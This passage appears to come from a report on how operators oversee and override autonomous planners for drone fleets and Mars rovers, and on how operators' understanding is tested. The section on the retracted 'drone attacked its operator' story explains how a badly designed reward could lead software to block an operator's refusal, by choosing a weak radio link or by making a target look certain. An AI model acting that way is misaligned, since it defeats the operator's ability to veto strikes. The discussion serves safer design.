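6. **Decide what happens without an answer.** If the link fails, the operator may never have seen the request. The vehicle should have a safe fallback, such as staying outside radar cover, and a veto countdown should start only once the operator's station confirms that it has displayed the plan.

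The table applies the procedure to an armed drone on a secret version of the harbour mission.

| Action | If the action is wrong | If the drone waits | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to avoid another aircraft | Small detour | Possible collision | Act at once, then report |
| Photograph the north pier before the south pier | A few minutes lost | Little harm | Exception |
| Enter radar cover | The enemy may detect the drone | The photographs are late | Consent |
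| Fire a weapon | People may die | The target may escape | Consent, locked |

The answers can change with the mission. If the commander learns that the radar is off, the drone might be allowed to enter the area unless the operator vetoes it. If the north pier belongs to a neutral country, even the order of the photographs could matter, because the drone might have to cross that country's airspace to reach the pier first. The crossing should then be a separate action that needs consent. Otherwise, the operator could unknowingly approve it as part of a routine schedule change.

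## Overriding and replanning during the mission

Suppose the harbour commander approved route A without checking it against the radar, and notices the mistake after the drone has taken off. The commander can still intervene, but the planner keeps running afterwards, and some interventions do not stop it from sending the drone back towards the radar.

### Ways to step in

| Intervention | What the commander does | What the planner does next |
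|---|---|---|
| Stop | Orders the drone to circle where it is | Resumes route A when the order ends |
| Take over | Steers the drone around the radar by hand | Plans the shortest route from wherever the commander lets go |
| Forbid an action | Bans the drone from radar cover | Finds the shortest route that obeys the ban |
| Add a task | Adds a waypoint outside radar cover | Visits the waypoint, then takes the shortest path onward |
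| Change the goals | Gives each minute of exposure a cost | Counts exposure in every later plan |

Stopping is quick but not always safe. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it has to circle while it waits, and circling inside radar cover prolongs its exposure. A stop order therefore needs to specify a safe place for the drone to wait, such as the last point on the route outside radar cover.

Operators can also change the software's decision by giving it new information. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes drones that search a river for people in trouble. A drone that finds somebody compares the rescue boat's expected arrival time with the time another drone would need to deliver a float. If the operator knows the boat is running late and corrects its arrival time, the software may decide to send the float.

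Sometimes a safety feature has to be switched off. Most drones return to base when the battery runs low, but discussions with the US Navy identified a case where they shouldn't. If a drone has found someone overboard and no other help is near, it should stay, land on the water and serve as a beacon. The design that Agrawal and colleagues describe automatically switches off the return in this case, and the operator can switch it back on.

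### Why a rejected plan comes back

The harbour planner scores route A at 80 and route B at 110, and lower is better. If the commander rejects A and orders B, the scoring formula does not change, so the planner will keep ranking A above B for as long as the drone can still reach A. OPS-USERS alerts the operator to any plan that scores 10% better than the current one. With a similar rule, the harbour planner would propose A again immediately, because A's score is 27% lower than B's. The commander could end up rejecting A every few seconds, and might eventually accept it by mistake or stop reading the alerts.

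The commander objects to 20 minutes of radar exposure, so the ban has to restrict radar exposure. Banning only route A would not help much, because the planner could move one waypoint by a few hundred metres and offer an 80.2 km route with almost the same exposure.

A planner for German Army helicopter crews shows how useful one well-chosen constraint could be. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, describes simulated missions in which a helicopter carried troops while three drones scouted ahead. In some missions, the planner made the troops walk to their target and left them out of the helicopter's plan. The planner penalized walking heavily, but the rules allowed it and the software had not found a better plan in time. The plan looked broken to the pilots, and they didn't know why.

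Rejecting that plan would only have restarted the same search. Strenzke suggests that the pilot should be able to specify which helicopter must carry which troops and leave the rest to the planner. The planner could already handle such a constraint, but the pilots had no way to enter it on their screens.

### Turning an override into a constraint or a priority

Strenzke's planner describes every instruction by the same few properties. The table applies them to the harbour commander's objection.

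| Property | Choices | The commander's override |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An action or a state | Being inside radar cover |
| Sign | Required or forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hardness | Hard, or soft with a cost | Hard |
| Timing | At the start, at the end, or before or after a set time | Before the jammer comes on at 14:00 |
| Vehicle | One vehicle or a group | All vehicles |

The last row matters in a fleet that assigns its own tasks. If the operator bans only the drone from the bay, the search task remains open and the boat may take it. That is fine if the drone was short of fuel, but not if the operator has just learned that the bay is mined.

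A hard ban suits a commander who will not accept any exposure. A commander who would accept a little exposure can give it a weight instead, much like the adjustable priorities that Clare and colleagues tested. If the weight is high enough, the planner will rank B above A and stop proposing A.

An operator in a hurry has no time to fill in five fields. The software could instead find the biggest difference between the rejected plan and the one the operator chose, which here is 18 minutes of exposure, and offer to limit exposure for this flight or for the whole mission. This would only be a guess at the operator's reason, so the operator should be able to correct it later.

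Overrides also need an expiry time, because a ban that made sense until 14:00 may cause pointless detours at 16:00, when nobody remembers who entered it. A list of active overrides, each with its reason and expiry time, would make outdated ones easier to find.

### Why the planner's score can't judge an override

A constraint only removes options, so the best plan that obeys it can never score better than the best plan without it, as long as the scoring formula stays the same. If the screen shows the commander a warning that route B is 37.5% worse than route A, the warning is correct by the planner's formula but irrelevant to whether avoiding the radar is worthwhile.

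Strenzke ran two copies of the helicopter planner during missions with eight Army pilots. One kept the tasks that the pilots had given the drones and filled in the gaps, while the other ignored the pilots' choices. Over 395 planning requests, the best plans had an average cost of about 4,542 with the pilots' tasks and 9 without them. The pilots' tasks clearly made the plans worse by the planner's formula, though the ratio between the averages is meaningless because costs on this scale can be negative.

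Most of the time, the pilots sent two drones along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main route was dangerous. The planner did not account for uncertain threats, so it assigned no value to scouting an alternative. Strenzke offers this as one possible reason for the higher costs. When the pilots weighted a list of goals in a questionnaire, two added keeping one drone in reserve and gave it an average weight of 97.5 out of 100. No listed goal averaged more than 82.4.

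The pilots may have been right to include a spare route despite the added cost, but the cost figures cannot settle this because they leave out the danger the pilots were guarding against. A fair test would place threats on some main routes and compare how many helicopters reached their targets safely.

### Nine collaborators and an obedient operator

The OPS-USERS experiment with the coloured schedule shapes measured what people added to a mission. After about 30 minutes of training, 31 participants each ran three ten-minute missions. The software prompted them to review a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a different interval in each mission. It could produce plans faster, but Cummings and colleagues delayed the plans to control how often the prompts came.

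The "collaborators" were the nine participants who followed the prompts and changed about 30% of the proposals. One person played the obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval, accepting every schedule and adding no search tasks.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
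| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = 0.974) |

At 120 seconds, the collaborators found more targets without searching significantly more area, so they must have searched in better places or at better times. Cummings and colleagues think people were better at judging where to look and when to revisit an area. The planner's short search horizon left plenty of room for such judgements.

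Operators had less room to improve tracking. The planner already kept track of found targets 79% to 99% of the time, and operators could help only indirectly, for example by sending vehicles to look for lost targets. Attacks followed fixed rules. Once the operator had labelled a target hostile, the armed drone shadowed it and waited for permission to fire. Changing the schedule did not lead to more attacks, but a person had to approve each launch in both conditions, so this result doesn't show that people are unnecessary for attacks.

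The collaborators were busy for an average of 44% of the mission, well below the 70% warning level. They could therefore improve the search without becoming overloaded, at least for ten minutes.

The main problem is that the nine participants, whom the researchers selected for following the prompts, also performed significantly better than the other 22. The experiment therefore compared the best third of the participants with an obedient operator who added nothing. Hypothetical figures for the other 22 show how much the headline result depends on leaving them out. If they had found as many targets as the obedient operator, even a 50% gain among the nine would average out at about 15% across all 31. If they had found 20% fewer, the average gain would almost disappear.

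The nine also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. The result is good evidence that a cooperative, capable operator can improve this planner's searches, but not that an average operator would.

### People who ignored the prompts

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that uncooperative participants, who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own, increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards drones, and people with video game experience tended to cooperate more.

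This doesn't prove that ignoring the planner caused the poor results. The researchers controlled how often the prompts came, but the participants decided whether to follow them. Someone who was already struggling might have kept asking for new plans in the hope that one would help. Some of the distrust may also have been justified, since about 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them.

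A follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), let 29 people use a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Typical interval over the mission (median) |
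|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds |

The last column leaves out ten missions in which people turned the prompts off at some point. People tended to stay near the interval they were given, even though they could change it at any time, and missions that started with more frequent prompts produced significantly worse results. If a designer sets the starting interval to 30 seconds, operators will therefore often fail to correct it.

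However, longer intervals can delay new tasks. In the earlier experiment, the obedient operator's vehicles searched more area as the interval grew. Cummings and colleagues explain that vehicles search in their spare time and that new tracking or attack tasks have to wait for the next approved schedule, so some of the extra searching may have come from putting off other work. A better rule might be to hold back small improvements but show urgent changes immediately, so that the operator doesn't have to choose one interval for both.

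### When a local fix spoils the fleet's plan

Operators can improve a plan most when they have information the planner lacks, such as where targets are likely to hide. But they can do harm if they improve one vehicle's work without seeing how the change makes the rest of the fleet less effective.

In the earlier auction example, the boat tracked the ship for 12 points while the drone searched the bay for 9 and photographed the bridge for 4, a total of 25. Suppose the operator now takes over the drone and sends it after the ship because the drone is faster. The drone earns 10 points for tracking, but the boat now has to cover the bay and the bridge, where it is slower and can earn only 6 and 3. The total falls to 19, a loss of 6 points rather than the 2 the operator might expect from comparing the tracking scores alone.

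The operator may have a good reason to accept that loss, for example if the ship is about to outrun the boat. The screen should show the loss for the whole fleet before the operator commits to the change. It could also offer a less disruptive way to get the same result, such as adding a task to keep the ship in sight and letting the planner choose the vehicle.

Replanning after every small change can also cause trouble. Strenzke's planner built a new plan from scratch at each request. An operator who changes one task and sees five others move may not be able to tell which changes matter. Strenzke says this rarely caused confusion in the helicopter missions, because the planner had to keep every task the pilots had entered. On other systems, designers could add a small penalty for changing tasks that are already under way.

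### Taking over one drone out of fifteen

Before taking over a drone, the operator has to notice that it is in trouble and understand why. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres while the operator spends 15 seconds working out where it is.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how pilots' awareness changes with fleet size. Six experienced pilots wore mixed-reality headsets that showed a miniature 3D city with simulated drones inspecting its buildings. The drones usually flew themselves, but pilots could place new waypoints or steer one drone by hand while the others carried on. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute missions. The researchers froze each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the buildings and the drones.

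| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots still understood the mission fairly well as the fleet grew, but with ten drones they already knew much less about which ones had stopped and why. They need to know this to take over. Researchers call this detachment the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only supervise a system become slower to step in when it fails.

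With five drones, the pilots had time to reroute some to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded. One pilot would take over a drone that had lost its GPS signal, fly it to an open space and return it to automatic control. Another prepared for the largest fleet by placing waypoints before take-off.

The drop in output per drone at 15 drones may partly reflect a shortage of work rather than pilot overload. The buildings had 532 inspection points, so if each counted only once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 each. They averaged 32.1, which would be about 90% of all the points. The fall in the pilots' awareness is better evidence of overload, although larger fleets also had more GPS faults to keep track of.

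Xu and colleagues suggest five to ten drones as a practical range, but the study can't establish an exact limit because it had only six pilots, with large differences between them. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would supervise 15 only in a simulator. These figures apply to routine inspections with reliable automation, so the limit could be lower in bad weather or under attack.

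The display can make a takeover harder. An early version of FleetScape automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots reached the drone's controls faster but complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler.

Operators may still intervene late even if the automation acts when they don't. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme asked 64 people to use two to eight vehicles to collect objects from a simulated building. The building exploded after eight minutes, destroying any vehicle still inside. For half of the participants, an idle vehicle chose its own destination and waited 15 seconds for the operator to object. In the last minute, these vehicles automatically headed for the nearest exit they had found.

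Teams of six vehicles collected more objects than teams of four, but also lost more vehicles. Increasing the team from six to eight did not significantly change either result. The automatic exits did not significantly reduce losses. The researchers' computer model had predicted that this automation alone would reduce losses in small teams, but the observed losses were slightly higher with it than without it. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have relied on it too much, though they had no direct evidence of this. A vehicle deep inside the building might need more than a minute to get out, so an operator who waited for the automatic exit could be too late.

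### When the link is lost

An override works only if it reaches the vehicle. When OPS-USERS vehicles lose contact with the ground, they continue with the last approved plan. This allows a good search to continue, but the operator cannot correct a mistake in the plan until contact returns. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 10 km during a six-minute gap in communications.

A correction that reaches only some of the fleet can cause a new problem. Suppose the operator cancels the search of the bay because of mines, and the message reaches the drone but not the boat. The drone drops the task, and the boat may pick it up. The display should therefore show which vehicles have received a correction, and those vehicles should pass it on to the others.

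Strenzke proposes sending vehicles the operator's constraints along with the plan, so they can replan within those limits when something unexpected happens. If the harbour drone receives route B only as a list of waypoints, it has no information about why the route is so long. If it then meets a headwind while out of contact, its software may choose a shortcut through radar coverage to save fuel. If the drone also receives a limit on radar exposure, the software will reject that shortcut. Strenzke's vehicles didn't work this way, so the proposal remains a design idea.

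### The drone that "attacked" its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone ordered to destroy missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. According to the society's summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, the drone's software treated refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

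Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that the story spread widely, but no such test took place. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports his correction that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave.

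A badly designed score can reward software for blocking an operator's refusal. Suppose the software earns 10 points for each destroyed site and nothing for obeying a refusal. It then scores 0 if it obeys, but 10 if it stops the refusal from arriving and destroys the site. An ordinary mission planner could not choose to attack its operator, because its list of possible actions doesn't include that. But it may be able to choose a route where the radio link is weak, and a score that treats every override as a loss could favour that route.

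Even with a penalty for attacking the operator, the weak-link route would still be worth 10 points. Awarding points only for approved strikes would remove the benefit of blocking a refusal, but software that also controlled the approval screen could still gain by making a doubtful target look certain. The operator's authority is safer as a hard constraint than as part of the score. The drone may then fire only after it receives permission for that target, so it does not fire if the operator refuses or does not respond, or if the link is broken.

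## Planning for Mars rovers, where no one can step in

Radio signals took about 20 minutes to reach Mars in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Even over an unbroken link, an engineer who saw a rover heading for soft sand would be looking at a picture about 20 minutes old, and an order to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. At the average speed of one drive that month, the rover would cover about 65 metres in those 40 minutes.

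Because no one can step in during a Mars rover's drive, the team has to set its goals and approve the plan in advance, and any override has to wait for a later plan. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an override from late 2024. NASA's Perseverance rover had stopped on two drives because the ground was so featureless that its cameras couldn't measure its progress. For the next attempt, five Martian days after the second failure, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for that distance without moving forward.

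### Why users rarely pressed "plan all"

NASA landed two earlier rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes MAPGEN, the ground software that the rovers' teams used to plan each Martian day, or sol. The teams had 19.5 hours to study the previous sol's data, choose what to do next and send the commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make, so that no time or energy would go to waste.

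The scientists entered timing limits with their requests. For example, three pictures of the atmosphere might have to be taken at least 30 minutes but no more than six hours apart. MAPGEN combined these with resource limits and the mission's safety rules, such as a ban on moving the arm while driving. If a user dragged one activity to a new time, the software moved others to keep the plan valid.

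The software could also build the whole plan by itself. These plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but users rarely asked for them. The person running MAPGEN had to defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers, and the automatic plans had no structure that was easy to follow or explain. They also tended not to reflect preferences that nobody had put into the software, which are implicit goals in Linegang's terms.

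In early user tests, people struggled to analyse a complete automatic plan under time pressure, so the developers also offered smaller steps.

| Command | What the user chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the requests, limits and priorities | Which observations to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which observations to add next | Where they fitted in the existing plan |
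| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | The nearest time it could find that obeyed the rules |

Users mostly chose the second command and repeated it until the plan was full. At each step, the software tried to change the existing plan as little as possible. The result was similar to a fully automatic plan, but users could follow it because they had watched it being built and adjusted it as they went. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which is useful near a deadline. This account is based on the observations of Bresina and colleagues, who developed MAPGEN and do not report how often people used each command.

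MAPGEN was much worse at explaining why it couldn't fit something in. It could list the conflicting constraints, but during planning there might be hundreds, and only the developers used the list to find out why something didn't fit. The developers were working on ways to cut the lists to about a tenth of their length. Users also asked what they would have to drop for the rover to drive further, a question much like the contrastive ones that Krarup's software answers.

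Scientists also couldn't state preferences about timing, only hard limits. For example, they could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't ask for one as close to noon as possible. Bresina and Morris (2007) say in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of the ground system for the next rover mission, which landed Curiosity.

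### Explaining why an activity is missing

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the scheduler for Perseverance, which landed in February 2021. The team planned to use the scheduler first on the ground and later on the rover. Both versions share the same core algorithm, so the ground version can help predict what the rover will do.

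The scheduling software runs several thousand times slower on the rover than it would on a typical laptop, because the rover's processor is slow and has little time to spare for scheduling. The scheduler therefore uses a simple method. It takes activities in order of priority, gives each one a time that satisfies its limits, and never moves it again during that run. It also adds activities that nobody requested, such as warming up motors before a drive and putting the rover to sleep to recharge its battery.

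In this invented example, the scheduler has planned drilling that ends at 12:45. A photograph of the hole must start between 12:00 and 12:30 and after the drilling ends. Each limit alone allows many start times, but no time meets both, so the scheduler leaves the photograph out of the plan.

A tool called Crosscheck finds such conflicts in two stages:

1. It finds the earliest point in the scheduling at which the missing activity no longer fits. To do this, it reruns the scheduler with only the top half of the activities that came before the missing one. If the activity still doesn't fit, the cause lies in that half, and otherwise it lies in the other. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until it reaches a single step.
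2. It tests the activity's limits one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest group that leaves no possible time. In realistic plans, the group never had more than three members.

For the photograph, Crosscheck would report that the permitted start times conflict with the need to wait for the drilling. The planner could then allow a later photograph or move the drilling. This explanation is far easier to use than a list of hundreds of constraints. The scheduler's simplicity probably helps too, because an activity that never moves is easy to trace.

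Because the scheduler is this simple, an activity it leaves out may still have been feasible. If the drilling could have started an hour earlier, both activities would have fitted, but the scheduler doesn't go back to move it. Removing one conflict can also expose another later in the priority order.

Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck lists everything that used energy before a chosen time, with the biggest users first. In one sample list, warming up the driving and arm motors accounts for more than 90% of the total. The scheduler added both warm-ups itself, so a scientist looking only at the requested observations would miss the main cause. The list can mislead because it includes energy used before the battery was last full, which can't have caused a later shortage.

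During development, science planners tested Crosscheck every week. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually see what to change from its notes alone, though some scheduling terms were unfamiliar and new users would need thorough training. The paper does not compare planners who had the tool with planners who didn't.

### Letting the rover change its own schedule

The onboard version took control on 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). Before that, the rover carried out activities at times set by people on Earth. Those people had to allow for delays when setting the times, and this often wasted time. On Curiosity, activities had finished an average of 28% sooner than predicted.

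Chien reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026) that by December 2025 the onboard planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols, and that it revised the schedule an average of 16 times a day. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. In an earlier talk, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025), Chien noted that no fault had forced the team back to fixed schedules.

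The team still approves a plan before sending it, but the plan now permits many different schedules. On Sheridan's scale, the plan is at level 5 because it needs the team's consent. The rover's later changes are closer to level 7 because the team learns of them afterwards.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how engineers introduced this freedom slowly. The first test on Mars lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities. In the first stage of regular use, activities could start early or run late but had to stay in order. Later, the planner could reorder them within limits and add optional ones if there was enough time and energy. More than 150 staff took part in training, and for about six months an expert on the planner joined each planning team. The engineers assured scientists that they would still decide what each activity involved and when the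 rover was allowed to do it.

Optional activities have been a success. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of the optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the activities in the main plans. One scientist was delighted when the rover filmed in search of dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

The change also exposed a goal that no one had needed to state under fixed schedules, which was to start each drive by its latest safe start time. Those schedules left a gap before the drive, so it could still start on time if taking pictures ran late. The onboard planner removes such gaps to save time. Chien concludes that the team should now set a cut-off for the pictures. Any planner that removes spare time from a schedule, including one for drones, could cause the same problem.

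The team can also underestimate how much energy the rover has. Waldram explains that the ground software predicts a lower battery charge than the rover really has, so people plan less than it could do, and some of the energy the planner saves goes to waste. The team has also left off several of the planner's features, including support for preferred times, which MAPGEN's users had wanted, because the benefits didn't justify the work of testing and preparing them.

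### Two drives planned by an AI model

The onboard planner decides when to drive, but human rover planners normally choose the route by marking waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. Perseverance can then steer itself around obstacles and areas people have marked as forbidden. It did so for about 75% of its distance up to December 2025, according to a breakdown by Maimone and colleagues, although they write in their text that over 90% of its driving was autonomous.

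On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover followed waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. NASA reports that its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude high-resolution pictures from orbit and slope data, and that Claude identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples and plotted a continuous path. Anthropic adds that JPL also supplied knowledge from years of driving the rover. According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

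Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. As in Mercado's experiment, the reviewers had information that the planner, in this case Claude, lacked. Pictures taken from the ground gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route there more precisely. NASA's statement that the model used the same images and data as human planners therefore seems too broad.

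Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. The second drive took two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Rover planners could then use a program called Caspian to see why the rover had chosen one path over others along the way, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains.

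These drives show that a general-purpose model can plan a usable route on Mars, but not whether its routes are better or safer than those of human planners, because nobody planned the same drives both ways. The distances were not exceptional, since Perseverance had covered 411.7 metres in one sol that June. Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but it matters whether that estimate includes the time people spend checking.

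In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which suggests that the method was not yet routine. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. The two December drives account for only about 1% of that distance.

### What other vehicles can borrow

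Strenzke's idea of sending a vehicle the operator's constraints along with its plan has support in practice. Perseverance has rescheduled its own activities within its team's limits for hundreds of sols. A submersible out of contact or a drone whose link has failed could use the same approach. Operators of any vehicle could also build plans in small steps, as MAPGEN's users did, and give a new planner more freedom only as it proves reliable.

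People still need to revise the limits they set in advance. Perseverance was initially set not to drive itself up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a cautious limit based on a test rover's worst performance in sand. This worked for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the rover could not use its automatic navigation at all because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. Engineers later raised the limit after simulations showed this was safe. A drone operator who meets an overly strict limit during a flight may need to change it within seconds.

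In early 2025, a planning session for Perseverance averaged 6.5 hours, whereas OPS-USERS replanned in seconds. That difference in speed is one reason to be cautious about copying the Mars method. Another is that a rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, as Perseverance did on the featureless ground, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

The rover also has a far larger team. Up to 60 engineers have worked on its driving, arm and sampling systems alone, while one person supervised all four vehicles in OPS-USERS. Scientists and engineers can question a rover plan at a meeting, so someone may think of a goal that another person forgot. Even NASA finds it hard to maintain this expertise. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team in little more than a year and that, because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of the lost staff.

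A rover on Mars also has no opponent to jam its signals or block its route, though terrain can trap it, as happened to Spirit in 2009. An opponent who worked out a drone's limits could exploit them, for example by switching on a radar to push it towards a defended area. Limits approved hours earlier might then be dangerous, and the operator would need a way to change them during the flight.

A drone operator with a reliable link can also postpone some decisions, such as whether to enter radar coverage. A Mars team has to put such decisions into the plan before the rover sets off.

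## Testing whether operators understand the planner

Anyone judging whether a system is ready needs to know whether its operators can predict what the planner will do, spot a bad plan and correct it. Operators' preparation varies widely. Perseverance's team had months to get used to the onboard planner, with an expert on hand, while participants in one OPS-USERS experiment had about 45 minutes of training.

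High ratings for trust and satisfaction don't show whether operators understand the planner. An operator who approves every plan without looking at it may trust the planner, like the display and find the work easy.

### Four measures and their blind spots

| Measure | Example | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next plan | "A headwind has slowed the drone. Which route will the planner choose now?" | The operator expects a bad plan and sees nothing wrong with it |
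| Questions while the simulation is frozen | "Which vehicles are inside radar cover?" | The operator knows where the vehicles are but not why |
| Rating scales | "How well do you understand the planner, from 1 to 7?" | The operator is confident but wrong |
| Seeding flawed plans | One plan in five breaks an order or relies on old information | The operator rejects plans for the wrong reasons, or would miss flaws that nobody thought to include |

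Asking operators to predict what the planner will do is the most direct test of their mental model, but easy questions don't show whether they understand it. Suppose the planner sends the nearest vehicle in 14 of 20 test situations. An operator who thinks it always sends the nearest one will score 70% while knowing nothing about how it weighs fuel or priorities. The test needs plenty of cases where the simple rule fails, such as when the nearest vehicle is about to refuel. If the vehicles swap tasks among themselves, as they do in OPS-USERS, even an expert may be unable to predict which one will respond, so it is fairer to ask which tasks the fleet will complete and which it will drop.

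Operators should also predict the effect of their own corrections. In the harbour example, a tester could ask where the drone will go after it reaches a waypoint that the operator has added outside radar cover. An operator who answers that the drone will stay out of radar cover has misunderstood what a waypoint does.

Researchers can test situation awareness by freezing the simulation and questioning the operator. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) draws on earlier work that distinguishes three kinds of awareness in human-AI teams: awareness of the task, of the AI system, and of how the person and the system are coordinating. An operator might know that nobody is searching the bay but not that the boat left to refuel, or might know both but wrongly believe that the boat has received an order to return. Questions only about positions would miss both of these gaps.

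Freezes have drawbacks too. Because the screen is hidden, they partly test memory, and an operator who can find the fuel level in two seconds may not need to remember it. The questions also show operators what the testers consider important, so after two questions about fuel, most people will start watching the fuel level.

Self-ratings are least reliable when an operator has lost awareness of the situation, which is when they matter most. Hildebrandt cites accident research which found that the operators involved often did not recognise this loss. MIRIAM users' ratings of their own understanding have the same weakness. Ratings are still useful for finding irritating displays and excessive workload. Testers can learn more from them by also asking how sure the operator is of each prediction, because an operator who is certain of 20 answers and wrong about six is more dangerous than one who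 gets the same six wrong but knows they were guesses.

### Recording the operator's first judgement

A test can also go wrong by recording only the final decision. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 people recruited online to approve or abort a probe's landing on Mars. All saw charts of the proposed trajectory, including its speed and heating. Some also saw current conditions, including dust storms and the positions of navigation satellites. Participants made a first judgement, then saw a computer's verdict and made a final decision.

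Before seeing the computer's verdict, people who didn't know the conditions tended to agree with it 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for people who did. After seeing the verdict, both groups agreed with it about 90% of the time on average. An evaluator who saw only the final decisions would have concluded that knowing the conditions made no difference, when the less informed people were relying on the computer.

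The computer in this experiment was always right, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Everyone who switched to its answer therefore improved their score, and the experiment could not show how many would have switched if the computer had been wrong. Testers have to include bad advice to measure that.

### An operator who is right 84% of the time

In this hypothetical test, operators review 100 plans, 20 of them flawed. Operator 1 accepts 76 of the 80 good plans and rejects 8 of the 20 flawed ones, while Operator 2 is more suspicious of the plans.

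| Result | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Flawed plans rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Flawed plans approved | 60% | 20% | 100% |

Operators 1 and 2 are both right 84% of the time, only four points better than someone who approves everything. Operator 1 approves 12 of the 20 flawed plans, while operator 2 approves four. If approving a flawed plan could lead to the loss of an aircraft and a needless rejection adds a minute of replanning, operator 2 is far safer.

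A simple way to separate them is to subtract one rejection rate from the other:

discrimination = share of flawed plans rejected − share of good plans rejected

Operator 1 scores 40% − 5% = 35 points and operator 2 scores 80% − 15% = 65 points. An operator who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero. The difference doesn't show which kind of mistake is worse, so a test report should also give both rates.

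Overall accuracy is even more misleading when flaws are rare. If only two plans in 100 were flawed and operator 1 had the same error rates on sound and flawed plans as before, 93.9% of operator 1's decisions would be correct. An operator who approved every plan without checking would be correct 98% of the time and would therefore appear better.

A test with only 20 flawed plans gives an imprecise estimate of an operator's catch rate. Operator 1's eight catches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and someone who caught all 20 could still miss as many as 14% in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than one flaw in 20, testers would need 59 flawed plans and no misses. If one plan in five is flawed and each takes 15 seconds to review, the operator would have to review 295 plans, which would take about 74 minutes, ideally spread over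 several sessions.

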